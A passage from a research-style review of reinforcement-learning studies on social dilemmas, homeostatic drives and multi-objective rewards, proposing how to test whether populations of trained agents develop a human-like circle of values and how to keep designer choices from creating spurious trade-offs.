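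It is unclear how much these agents would differ. Govoni and colleagues doubt that random variation alone can reliably produce differences as wide as those among animals. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) note that simple independent learners often end up in mutual defection. The choice of dilemmas therefore matters, because the study could not detect an axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence if every agent became equally selfish.

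### Choosing the dilemmas

For decades, researchers modelled social dilemmas as games in which each player picks "cooperate" or "defect". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced versions in which agents must learn to cooperate or defect through many small movements.

In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the target for a while, which earns nothing directly but leaves more apples for the attacker. Agents learned to attack more often when apples were scarce and when hits removed a rival for longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both earn a reward if they are close together when one catches it. The wolves made more joint captures when the bonus for hunting together was larger.

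To check that these worlds contained dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues matched cooperative and defecting agents against each other and recorded four average payoffs:

- R, when both cooperate
- P, when both defect
- T, for defecting against a cooperator
- S, for cooperating with a defector

In a social dilemma, R must exceed both P and S, and 2R must exceed T + S. Agents must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

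Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. They explain that hitting a rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. Across agents of different ability, aggression in Gathering would therefore rise together with cooperation in Wolfpack, and researchers could easily mistake this effect of skill for a sign that the two are neighbouring values. All agents in a population study should have networks of the same size.

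Researchers should be just as careful with other settings. For example, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more in both games. Varying this weight across agents would create an axis from selfish to cooperative behaviour, so the main study should vary only the random starting points.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, provide a current set of nine worlds, including three versions of one called Commons Harvest. They also chose a measure of cooperation for each:

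| World | Source of the dilemma | Measure of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking the other player's coins harms that player | Coins of one's own colour collected |
| Commons Harvest (three maps) | Apples regrow only if agents leave some uneaten | Apples left on the map |
| Clean Up | Apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river | River tiles cleaned |
| Coop Mining | One agent can mine iron, but gold takes several | Gold mined |
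| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms reward only the other agents | Blue mushrooms eaten |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens become more valuable when given away | Tokens received |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Defecting pays best against a cooperator | "Cooperate" tokens collected |

Researchers need to change some of these measures before using them to compare individuals. The number of apples left on the map describes the whole group. The number of tokens an agent receives depends on how generous the others are, so a study of individuals should count the tokens each agent gives. Guo and colleagues also point out that many apples may remain because agents hardly harvest, which could reflect extreme restraint or a failure to learn.

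A more basic limitation is that every measure concerns cooperation. Even a perfect set of scores from these worlds would be little help in measuring exploration, safety or obedience to rules. To study the value circle, researchers would have to add unexplored areas, predators and rules to worlds like these.

The computing time is manageable. Guo and colleagues can train agents in simple worlds such as Coins for a billion steps in under three hours, using one graphics processor and 14 processor cores. An earlier suite took about 150 hours with one software library and 1,300 with another. At three hours each, 250 runs would take about a month on one such machine, compared with more than four years at 150 hours each. Richer worlds and separate networks would take longer, but researchers can run many machines at once.

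Including dilemmas with more than one stable outcome would help produce agents that differ. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gives the higher payoff, so most agents may learn the same behaviour. In Chicken, the best response to an aggressive opponent is to yield, so either player can end up with the higher payoff. In a Stag Hunt, it is best to cooperate with a cooperator and play safe with anyone else. In the last two games, early luck can lead otherwise identical agents to behave differently.

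### Installing a concern for others

Another way to get variety is to give agents different preferences. Psychologists use "social value orientation" for how much weight people give to their own outcomes and to those of others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a setting for artificial agents. They describe how reward is divided with an angle:

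θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent earns 10 and the others average 10, the angle is 45 degrees. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual angle. A target of 0 degrees favours the agent itself, 45 degrees favours equal shares, and 90 degrees favours the others.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, each with its own policy, in a harvesting game and in a version of Clean Up. They examined one mixed population from each game, with target angles averaging 75 degrees. In the harvesting game, agents with higher targets kept farther away from other agents and were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch, which would have destroyed the patch. In Clean Up, agents with higher targets removed more pollution and went to clean while more apples were still available.

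These results show that one setting can influence several behaviours. The researchers built in the axis between self and others, so the results don't show that it arises by itself. Behaviours that depend on the target angle will correlate in the way a single trade-off would produce, whatever else the agents have learned.

Assigning agents angles from a wider range could itself produce a circle. McKee and colleagues used only 0 to 90 degrees, but note that the possible preferences form a complete ring. For example, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a competitive orientation, in which an agent tries to maximise the gap between its own outcome and that of others. Across agents spread evenly around the ring, the weight placed on one's own reward would be uncorrelated with the weight placed on the rewards of others.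 If the agents' behaviour followed these weights closely, it could form a circle for that reason alone. But both dimensions would concern who gets the reward, so this circle would have no counterpart to Schwartz's axis between openness and conservation.

Installed preferences, like known reward weights, are still useful for checking the probes, as long as the preferences differ enough to affect behaviour. When Guo and colleagues varied the target angle in Clean Up, the agents' collective reward was close to zero at 0 and 22.5 degrees, but rose to about 50 at 45 degrees and 1,410 at 90 degrees.

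McKee and colleagues also found that agents with the same preferences can play very different roles. Populations of only altruists, with a target of 90 degrees, did well overall in the harvesting game, but a small fraction of the agents collected most of the reward. Equality averaged 0.29 on a scale where 1 means equal shares, compared with 0.90 in selfish populations. An agent that collects most of the food may look selfish only because its companions leave it there. Researchers can check this by testing every agent with the same unfamiliar partners.

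### Bias towards one's own group

The closest precedent for the whole design is an experiment on group bias by Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*. They trained eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own network that started with random weights and took pixels as input. Agents collected coloured resources and then fired a beam at another agent that had also collected some. The more similar their collections were, the more reward they earned. The agents' own colour did not affect the reward.

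Agents played some episodes only with their own colour. In the others, the mix varied by condition from eight agents of one colour to four of each, which controlled how much contact the groups had. During training, the researchers regularly froze copies of agents and placed each copy in a small room with two immobile agents, one red and one blue. An unbiased agent would choose each colour half the time.

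The agents were biased towards their own colour. The bias was strongest when the groups never met, and weaker the more contact they had. If the groups had any contact, the bias also declined as training continued.

Changes to the experiment helped identify the cause of the bias. Making the colours more similar reduced it. A wall that let the groups see but not reach each other made it very strong, so seeing the other group was not enough to remove it. The bias disappeared when the researchers divided the world into cells where most agents could interact only with agents of the other colour.

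Köster and colleagues also found that behaviour within a group can be a poor guide to an individual's preferences. Agents that had trained with equal numbers of both colours interacted more with their own colour when they joined biased agents, because the biased agents partly determined who interacted with whom. The frozen choice test avoids this problem because the two possible partners cannot act.

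In one version of the experiment, each group contained one agent that was a worse partner, because meeting it froze both agents for longer. A single pixel distinguished each agent from the rest. Agents were generally better at avoiding the bad partner in their own group than the one in the other group. This difference correlated with group bias at 0.63 across 13 runs, and at 0.58 across another 13 in which the pixel was harder to see. However, the length of the freeze also varied between runs, which could explain part of the correlation.

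The main comparisons also treat 12 agents from the same training run as separate data points, which weakens the statistics because the agents had learned from one another. Köster and colleagues did repeat one condition, with six agents of one colour and two of the other, four more times.

The most likely explanation for this bias is that agents learned that their own group was rewarding before they learned the same about the other group. Both colours were equally rewarding throughout, and the bias faded as agents gained experience with the other group. A bias that disappears with further training while the rewards stay the same may be incomplete learning and not a value, even if it resembles loyalty to one's own group.

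Researchers should freeze agents at several points in training, because a single late measurement could catch some agents before they lose a bias and others afterwards. The resulting differences would reflect how quickly the agents learned, and could correlate with any other behaviour that depends on learning speed. Researchers should keep only behaviours that have levelled off, and report those still changing separately.

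Freezing agents can also make an outdated belief look like a commitment. Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, trained agents to choose rowing partners in communities where colour predicted who would cooperate. They then froze the agents and moved them to a community where colour did not predict cooperation. The agents kept choosing by colour, even though this reduced their reward.

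Giving up reward is normally evidence of a value, but a frozen agent cannot learn that its community has changed. Researchers could therefore let a second copy keep learning in the new community. If the copy soon ignores colour, the original preference was probably just a belief about who would cooperate.

This check would eventually eliminate too much, because an agent that learns from reward should in time drop any habit that clearly reduces its reward. Lasting differences are more likely where several strategies earn equal reward, or where the behaviour of other agents keeps each strategy stable.

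### Dominance

Agents can keep one another's behaviour stable, as in a pecking order. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) trained 300 populations of six agents with separate networks in a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the agents formed random pairs and chose to play "hawk" or "dove". A hawk that met a dove earned 5 and the dove lost 2. Two doves earned nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. Each agent observed only which opponent it was facing.

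In every population, the agents settled into a hierarchy. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sets of winners. The 300 populations produced 248 of these, and only 17 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A. If the winner of each pair were random, only about 2% of hierarchies would be free of cycles.

Which agent got which rank seems to have been random. Assuming each of the 17 cyclic hierarchies appeared once, the other 283 populations produced 231 different rankings, close to the roughly 234 expected if all 720 possible rankings of six agents were equally likely.

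These hierarchies resemble control over others, one part of Schwartz's power value. But the agents' aggression depended on their opponents. An agent in the middle of the hierarchy played hawk against those below it and dove against those above. Since agents observed only their opponent's identity, the game can't show whether a high-ranking agent would try to dominate a stranger. A population study could test this in a richer world, where an unfamiliar agent has a visible body and competes for the same food.

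The hierarchy can also outlast the agents that created it. In a second experiment, Rachum and colleagues moved experienced agents into a new population with untrained ones, which learned the same hierarchy from them. Rank is therefore partly a property of the group, and a dominant agent does not necessarily give more weight to power than a subordinate one.

### Obedience to arbitrary rules

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied something closer to conformity. Populations of 12 agents, each with its own network, foraged for berries worth four points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, other berries became worth only one point. The delay made it hard to learn which berry had caused the damage.

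The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 15 populations for each. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. The others could punish that agent with a beam, earning 15 points while it lost 35. In the third, a harmless berry was taboo as well.

Agents never learned to avoid poisonous berries unless eating them was taboo. When it was, they first learned to punish offenders and then to avoid the berries. For part of the training, populations with an additional, pointless taboo earned the most. Köster and colleagues explain that the extra taboo gave agents more practice at punishing, which also helped them enforce the useful one.

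They also placed frozen agents alone in an empty room with a single berry. Agents trained with the pointless taboo avoided the harmless berry even though nobody there could punish them. This looks like conformity, but the agents may not have noticed that they were safe. To find out, researchers would have to train agents both in places where others can punish them and in places where nobody can, then test whether agents that have learned the difference still obey the taboo when they are safe.

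The study also came close to the final step of the design by correlating two behaviours across populations. In populations where probed agents punished offenders more readily early in training, they ate less poison later. The correlation was −0.86 when only the poisonous berry was taboo, and −0.46 with both taboos. The second figure is very uncertain because there were only 15 populations, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.79 to 0.07. With 250 populations, the same correlation would have an interval from about −0.55 to −0.36.

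Köster and colleagues chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. Their experiment therefore shows how agents learn to enforce and follow rules, but not whether agents would invent rules themselves.

### What a combined study would add

The agents in these experiments developed group bias, dominance and obedience, but in different environments. The results therefore don't show how these traits relate to each other, which is the subject of Schwartz's theory. For example, we can't tell whether agents that favour their own group are also more obedient, or whether dominant agents are less generous.

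A first combined study could measure benevolence, conformity and power in the same agents. To measure benevolence, it would need to test whether an agent gives up reward to help another, since choosing a partner of the same colour does not show that an agent would help it. In the human circle of values, conformity is next to benevolence, security lies between conformity and power, and benevolence and power are the farthest apart of the three pairs. If agents share this pattern, the correlation should be highest between benevolence and conformity and lowest between benevolence and power. This result would be only weak evidence, because three correlations can be ranked in six ways, so the predicted ranking would appear by chance one time in six.

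Such a study would also have to separate differences within populations from differences between them. In Chicken Coop, aggression varies widely within a population, but its average should be about the same everywhere, because nearly every pair has one hawk and one dove. Obedience might do the opposite, if most members of a population obey its rules but some populations enforce them better than others. The covariance between two behaviours is the sum of two parts:

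total covariance = covariance between populations + covariance within populations

If aggression varied only within populations and obedience only between them, their covariance would be zero at both levels, and the two behaviours would appear unrelated however strongly the underlying goals conflicted. Researchers should therefore report correlations both within and between populations, and check that each behaviour varies at both levels. They could move agents between populations during training, so that agents with different experiences of enforcement live together. The correlations within populations would better match most human surveys, which compare people in the same country.

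A full test would need more goals. One suitable world would have scarce food, a river to clean, predators, unexplored areas, familiar and unfamiliar partners, and a rule that others enforce. Every agent would face all of these during training and then be probed for the nine values other than tradition. Nine values give 36 pairwise correlations, enough to test the order of the values around a circle. Training more agents alone, or with scrambled rewards, would help show whether any circle came from living together or from the way the designer built the world.

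## Testing agents trained on several competing rewards

Agents in social dilemmas have both companions and competing goals, so experiments with them can't show whether a human-like trade-off structure comes from living with others or simply from having competing goals. Training agents alone on several competing rewards removes the companions but keeps the competing goals. If solitary agents still develop the structure, living with others isn't necessary for it.

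Only hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and the personal side of security have plausible counterparts in a solitary agent, so it can't show the whole value circle. Four goals can be arranged in a circle in only three distinct ways, so the human order, in which stimulation lies opposite security, would appear by chance one time in three. Adding goals that match none of the ten values, such as water, rest and warmth, would let researchers test whether the goals form a circle at all, but not whether the full order is the human one.

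### Keeping needs near a set point

In homeostatic learning, an agent has internal quantities, such as energy and water, and tries to keep each near an ideal level called its set point. The agent's drive measures its overall distance from these levels, and its reward at each step is the fall in drive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out the theory. Their drive function is

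D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of need *i*, hᵢ* is its set point, and *n* and *m* are constants that the designer chooses.

Suppose *n* is 4, *m* is 2, both set points are 5, and an agent has 3 units of food and 2 of water. It is 2 units short of food and 3 short of water, so its drive is √(2⁴ + 3⁴), or 9.85. Eating one unit of food would lower the drive to √(1⁴ + 3⁴), or 9.06, for a reward of 0.79. Drinking one unit of water would lower it to √(2⁴ + 2⁴), or 5.66, for a reward of 4.19. Drinking is therefore about five times as rewarding as eating, although the agent's water shortage is only one unit larger than its food shortage.

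Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to keeping the needs stable. The equivalence depends on discounting. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the total reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can earn more only by keeping its later drives low.

However, the drive function can create trade-offs that don't come from the environment. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin explain in a 2025 review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, that being short of one thing can lower the reward from another. In their example, the same unit of food gives a reward of 3 if the agent has all the water it needs, 0.79 if it is 3 units short of water, and 0.46 if it is 4 units short. Thirst therefore makes eating less rewarding, regardless of where the food and water are.

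The same function can make an agent cautious. Suppose food is the only need and the agent is four units short, which gives a drive of 16. Two certain units of food would give a reward of 12, while an even chance of four units or nothing would give an average reward of 8. The agent prefers the certain meal because of the function's exponents, although the choice looks like a concern for security.

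Researchers can check for both effects by changing the constants. With *m* set to 1, each need contributes separately to the drive, so thirst no longer affects the reward for eating. Setting *n* to 1 as well makes every unit of food equally rewarding until the agent reaches its set point, which removes this source of caution. A trade-off that appears under all these settings is more likely to come from the agent's world than from the choice of constants.

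Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) note in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that Keramati and Gutkin did not simulate agents moving through a physical environment. Later work did, including *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), which placed a single agent in a square containing two resources. Moving caused muscle fatigue, and going too long without sleep caused another kind of fatigue. The agent learned to regulate its needs as they changed. Such environments are useful for studying trade-offs because each trip for a resource also affects the need for rest.

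### One network or a module for each need

An agent can weigh its needs in a single network or have a separate learner for each. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent saw the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. Each agent learned over a single life of 30,000 steps.

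The single network learned from the fall in total drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each learning from one need alone and giving every possible move a score. The agent added up each move's four scores and usually took the move with the highest total. Each design had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single network performed better when it began with a long period of random moves, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the module for water leads the agent to places the other modules would not have taken it, so using a known resource for one need also serves as exploration for the others. The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), also found that modular agents explored without special encouragement and coped well with changing worlds and larger numbers of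 needs.

A modular agent may travel widely without giving any weight to novelty, because its different needs lead it to different places. Researchers measuring openness to change should therefore test novelty-seeking when all the other needs are at their set points.

Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues also fixed one internal level at 20, far above its set point. The single network then did worse at regulating the other three needs and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent was barely affected. The drive function probably explains some of this difference. When one need is 15 units from its set point, the single network earns only about 0.002 for correcting a one-unit shortage of another, compared with 1 if all the other needs are met. The modular agent's rewards don't shrink this way because each module's reward depends only on its own need.

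The experiments compared how well agents regulated their needs, not which needs they served together. The layout is also poorly suited to detecting a value circle. Agents could move only horizontally or vertically, so neighbouring corners were about 10 steps apart and opposite corners about 20. These distances alone might cause needs served in neighbouring corners to rise together, so that the four needs formed a circle matching the map. Researchers can avoid this by placing the resources randomly for each agent.

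### Trade-offs that come from the learner

An agent can also neglect some of its needs even when nothing in the world or the reward requires it to. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with three needs: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need grew at every step on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent earned a reward for reducing it. The agent also earned a reward for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

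When the needs grew by 1/20 per step, 9 of 10 agents learned to keep picking up the key and dropping it. This kept the need to pick things up at 0.10 to 0.33 on average, while the other two needs stayed above 0.9. When the needs grew by 1/160 per step, none of 20 agents did this.

The habit did not help the agents get more reward. Metoyer tested nine of the agents on 200 layouts, and their average total reward was −0.94, although every layout had at least one route to the goal that gave 0.97 or more. At a growth rate of 1/40, the habit appeared in 9 of 20 agents. It appeared in none of 20 when Metoyer switched off a step in the learning algorithm that rescales its estimates of how good each action was. The habit did not last in a second task.

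The behaviour of these agents alone doesn't show whether picking things up conflicts with opening doors or the agents failed to learn to do both well. To find out, researchers can calculate, as Metoyer did, what an agent could have achieved. If it could have done better at both, the conflict comes from how it learned. They should also repeat the study with a second learning algorithm, because a trade-off that disappears when the algorithm changes is unlikely to be general to agents with competing goals.

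Shortcuts can instead hide a conflict. In another of Metoyer's experiments, agents had an action that reset all three needs at once. They learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset action, although completing the task would still have earned more. Their needs stayed low throughout. In a study of trade-offs, such agents would seem to have needs that never compete.

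### Learning from several rewards at once

Multi-objective reinforcement learning doesn't require set points. The agent usually maximises a weighted total of separate rewards, one for each goal.

The best available compromises make up the Pareto front, on which no goal can gain without another losing. Suppose a forager can follow one of four policies:

| Policy | Food | New places | Total with equal weights (0.5 each) | Total with weights of 0.8 on food and 0.2 on new places |
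|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the orchard | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Travel all day | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Alternate between the two | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wander at random | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first three policies are on the front. Wandering at random isn't, because alternating is better for both goals.

The table also shows how weighted totals can split a population into clusters. Whatever the weights, alternating scores 5 and at least one of staying and travelling scores 6 or more. The foragers will therefore never alternate, and will look more divided between food and novelty than they need to be in this world.

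One solution is to combine the rewards with a different formula. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) studies a formula that gives more attention to goals that are lagging behind. It proves that, under certain conditions in a world with a fixed list of situations, each set of priorities leads to exactly one combination of scores on the front, and a small change in priorities changes the scores only slightly. But this formula may, like the drive function, create some trade-offs itself, so it would be sensible to run the study with both formulas.

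Researchers can train a separate agent for each set of weights, or train one policy that takes the weights as an input and gets new ones in each episode. The second method takes less compute, but the policy may not respond to the weights as intended. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 sets of weights in three games. In Tetris, the agent generally achieved more of a goal when its weight was higher, with rank correlations from 0.70 to 0.87. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for one goal but −0.66 for another, so the agent tended to achieve less of the second goal when its weight was higher.

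Researchers studying trade-offs should run the same check and redesign any goal if changing its weight doesn't change the agent's behavior. They should also train separate agents for the main test. Otherwise, 250 sets of weights would produce 250 versions of one learner, and any odd habit it had picked up could affect them all.

The number of goals shouldn't be an obstacle. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes tests in an environment with sixteen.

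### Correlating goals across agents with random weights

A population of solitary agents with different priorities can provide a counterpart to the human surveys. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the rewards, leaving out pairs that conflict by definition.
2. Train an agent on each reward alone, and use the amount it earns to put the rewards on a common scale.
3. Draw every weight at random, independently of the others, for each agent.
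4. Train about 250 agents separately.
5. Freeze the agents and test them all on the same set of new maps, counting meals, injuries or rooms visited instead of weighted reward.
6. Correlate these counts across agents.

The first step is easy to get wrong. In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin (2026) measured how well an agent learning to play ping-pong satisfied four needs, including novelty and expectedness. These two resemble the human values of stimulation and security, but if "novel" means "unexpected", they conflict by definition, whatever world the agent is in.

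The third step departs from the common practice of making the weights add up to 1, which makes them negatively correlated because a larger weight on one goal leaves less for the others. Independent weights will also correlate slightly by chance. With 250 agents and eight goals, one or two of the 28 pairs of weights should have a correlation beyond ±0.12. Researchers can redraw the weights until all the correlations are close to zero.

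Any substantial correlation between achievements must then come from the world or the learner. Suppose that raising the weight on food by one unit adds 1 to an agent's food score and takes 0.5 from its safety score, and that the weight on safety has the reverse effect:

food = w₁ − 0.5w₂

safety = w₂ − 0.5w₁

If the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are independent and have equal variance, food and safety correlate at −0.8 across agents. The correlation would be 0.8 if each weight instead added half its value to the other goal, and zero if each weight affected only its own goal.

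The learner's contribution is harder to remove. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) points out that when goals are well aligned, adding one can make the others easier to learn. An agent rewarded for visiting new places might get better at finding food just because it practices moving around more. Researchers can test for this by training some agents for much longer. If the correlation came from practice, it should weaken as the agents that had less practice catch up.

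The closest existing example is a table of correlations in *UBCL* (Cilan and Özgövde, 2025), a study of controllable styles of play in a video game. Two teams of two agents scored points by collecting coins, collecting diamonds that lay near deadly characters, or killing opponents. The agents learned without human play data. In each game, every agent received a random target for six features of its behaviour and earned reward for moving closer to it. The features were the shares of its score from coins, diamonds and kills, its total score, its distance from its teammate, and how much of the map it visited.

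Cilan and Özgövde correlated the six features over 1,250 games. Agents that covered more of the map tended to score slightly more, because both collecting coins and fighting require travel. Neighbouring goals could arise in this way without anyone rewarding their combination.

The strongest negative correlation, −0.60, was between the shares from diamonds and kills. Cilan and Özgövde attribute it to the rule that the three shares must add up to 1. That rule makes some conflict unavoidable but doesn't determine how strongly each pair conflicts. The target shares for diamonds and kills correlate at only about −0.14 under the method they used to draw targets in training. If the test games used the same method, most of the observed conflict must have another source. Coins may have been worth so little that diamonds and kills made up most of the score, which would leave agents to trade one for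 the other.

The study is only a partial precedent because its agents were not solitary, all shared one policy, and were rewarded for matching a target instead of achieving as much as possible. For comparison, Cilan and Özgövde also trained a policy with random reward weights, which is closer to the procedure described here. That policy produced mostly extreme behaviour, as one would expect from the forager example.

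### Raising one need at a time

To study how one agent makes its choices, researchers can raise a single need and record which other activities the agent does more or less often. With a homeostatic agent, for example, they would lower its energy and leave everything else the same. With a policy that takes weights as an input, they can change the weights during an episode. De las Heras Molins and colleagues did this halfway through a game of Tetris, moving all the weight to rotating pieces. After a short delay, the agent rotated pieces much more often.

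Suppose a forager normally spends a quarter of its time on each of four pursuits, and researchers then make it hungrier:

| Pursuit | Change in share of time | Change if the others lost time equally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | +12 points | +12 points | 0 |
| Drinking | +3 points | −4 points | +7 points |
| Exploring | −5 points | −4 points | −1 point |
| Sheltering | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

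More time spent eating leaves less time for other activities, so the fall in exploring isn't evidence of a special conflict. The last column is more informative. Drinking rises with eating, perhaps because the forager finds food and water in the same places, while sheltering accounts for much more than its share of the lost time.

Raising each need in turn would give a full table of effects. The effects may not be symmetrical. For example, hunger might stop a forager from exploring, while a lack of novelty has no effect on its eating. A circle has only one distance between any two goals, so researchers would have to average the two effects for each pair, but they should report large differences between them.

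The same test can separate competition for time from other links between needs. If researchers make the forager thirsty in a place with no water, it can't spend time drinking. If it then explores more, thirst probably makes it explore to find water. If it stops eating with food in reach, the drive function may be the cause. Researchers should then repeat the test on agents trained with separate drives.

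The raised need has to stay within the range that the agent experienced in training, unlike the level of 20 in the experiment by Dulberg and colleagues. Researchers also have to wait long enough to see the whole response. Yoshida and colleagues explain that when internal quantities affect one another, an agent may let one need get worse for a while because this reduces its total deviation later. In a short test, researchers could mistake this temporary worsening for a conflict.

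### Risk attitudes that nobody specified

An agent acting alone can become cautious or reckless without any reward for safety or danger. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) prove this for agents with a limited budget in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Gains add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the agent must stop when it runs out. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as possible within a fixed number of steps.

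The limit encourages caution because an agent that uses up its budget loses all its future rewards. But it also encourages gambling, because the agent can't lose more than it has, so a very large loss is no worse for it than one that just uses up the budget.

In an example from the study, an AI assistant has to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves if their satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask a vague question, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The last column assumes that the user's satisfaction is 10 and only one exchange remains:

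| Action | Possible results | Average without a limit | Average when it can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best without the limit. The limit makes a loss of 100 count as only 10, so the detailed answer becomes the best one for the assistant.

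When many exchanges remain and there is little satisfaction to spare, the assistant can instead do best by choosing the safest action, because losing the user would end all the remaining exchanges. When there is enough satisfaction to spare, it chooses the action with the best average outcome. An agent with a single goal can therefore avoid risk, seek it or be indifferent to it, depending on how much satisfaction it has to spare and how many exchanges are left.

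This gives the general account some support. A forager with low reserves and a long life ahead would have reason to avoid unfamiliar ground where it might find nothing. Exploration would then conflict with safety even if the designer had rewarded neither, much as openness to change conflicts with conservation in people.

But the proof covers only an agent that needs a single resource, already knows the odds, and always chooses the best action. An agent that has to learn the odds or balance several needs might behave differently. The attitudes also change with the agent's reserves, which is another reason to compare foragers only when their reserves are equal.

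Researchers could test the idea by training two groups of foragers with no reward for safety or novelty. Foragers in one group would die if they ran out of food, while those in the other would continue with an empty store. Both groups would receive reward in proportion to the food they ate, so the drive function could not make them cautious. If only the first group avoided unfamiliar ground when food was short, the risk of death would be the likely cause. Researchers could then add other needs and see whether foragers that are cautious about food also become cautious about water and shelter, as they should if caution is a general priority and not just a way of getting enough to eat.

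## Keeping the designer's values out of the experiment

An agent that has never seen human data can still reflect human ideas about values, because a person designed its world. If a researcher who expects exploration to conflict with safety puts all the unexplored ground near predators, the agents will show that conflict. Training 250 agents instead of ten will only make the result look more certain, because they are all trained in the same world.

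### Where the designer's choices enter

The designer decides which goals exist. If those goals are chosen to resemble Schwartz's values, they will be ones that conflict in people, and the designer may also build the usual human reasons for the conflict into the agents' environment. McKee and colleagues openly built in a dimension between self and others by giving each agent a target for sharing reward, but a designer can also build one in by accident.

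The map determines which goals an agent can pursue on one trip, and the payoffs determine which are worth pursuing. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, studied simulated creatures that could kill each other with a single attack. When the researchers halved the damage, the creatures attacked much less and spent more time moving and eating. How aggressive these creatures seem therefore depends on the attack damage the researchers chose.

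Probes can create a conflict too. Suppose researchers score both novelty-seeking and caution from a single choice between an unexplored room and a familiar, safe one. The two scores will correlate at −1 whatever the agent's goals are, because choosing one room means refusing the other. Researchers need separate probes, such as a choice between new and familiar rooms that are equally safe, and one between safe and dangerous rooms that are equally familiar.

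Names can make a behaviour look more human than it is. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates prey and predators that inherit their rewards from their parents. It calls a reward for being near one's own kind a "social reward", and suggests that predators evolved one because following another predator can lead to prey. Someone looking for Schwartz's values might count this reward as benevolence, although it has more to do with finding prey.

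Finally, researchers choose which runs to report. Kanagawa and Doya disclose that the results for their richest environment come from 5 of 13 runs, because extinctions were frequent. Leaving out extinct populations can create a trade-off. Suppose populations are equally likely to be cautious or reckless, and equally likely to be generous or selfish, with no link between the two traits. If those that are both reckless and selfish die out, caution and generosity will correlate at −0.5 across the survivors.

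Researchers should report every run, as Bejjani and colleagues did, and save the agents, because nobody can reliably recreate a missing run from its seed alone. Bejjani and colleagues found that repeating a run from the same random seed did not reliably give the same result, since tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor grew over time.

### A circle made by the map

Suppose six resources, A to F, lie at equal distances around a ring. Each agent has one favourite and no preference among the other five. Travel is costly, so the agent makes 40% of its visits to its favourite, 20% to each neighbouring site, 8% to each site two steps away and 4% to the opposite one. If equal numbers of agents favour each resource, the visits correlate like this across agents:

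| Steps apart on the original ring | Correlation when all agents share one layout | Correlation when each agent has a random layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.46 | −0.20 |
| 3 (opposites) | −0.81 | −0.20 |

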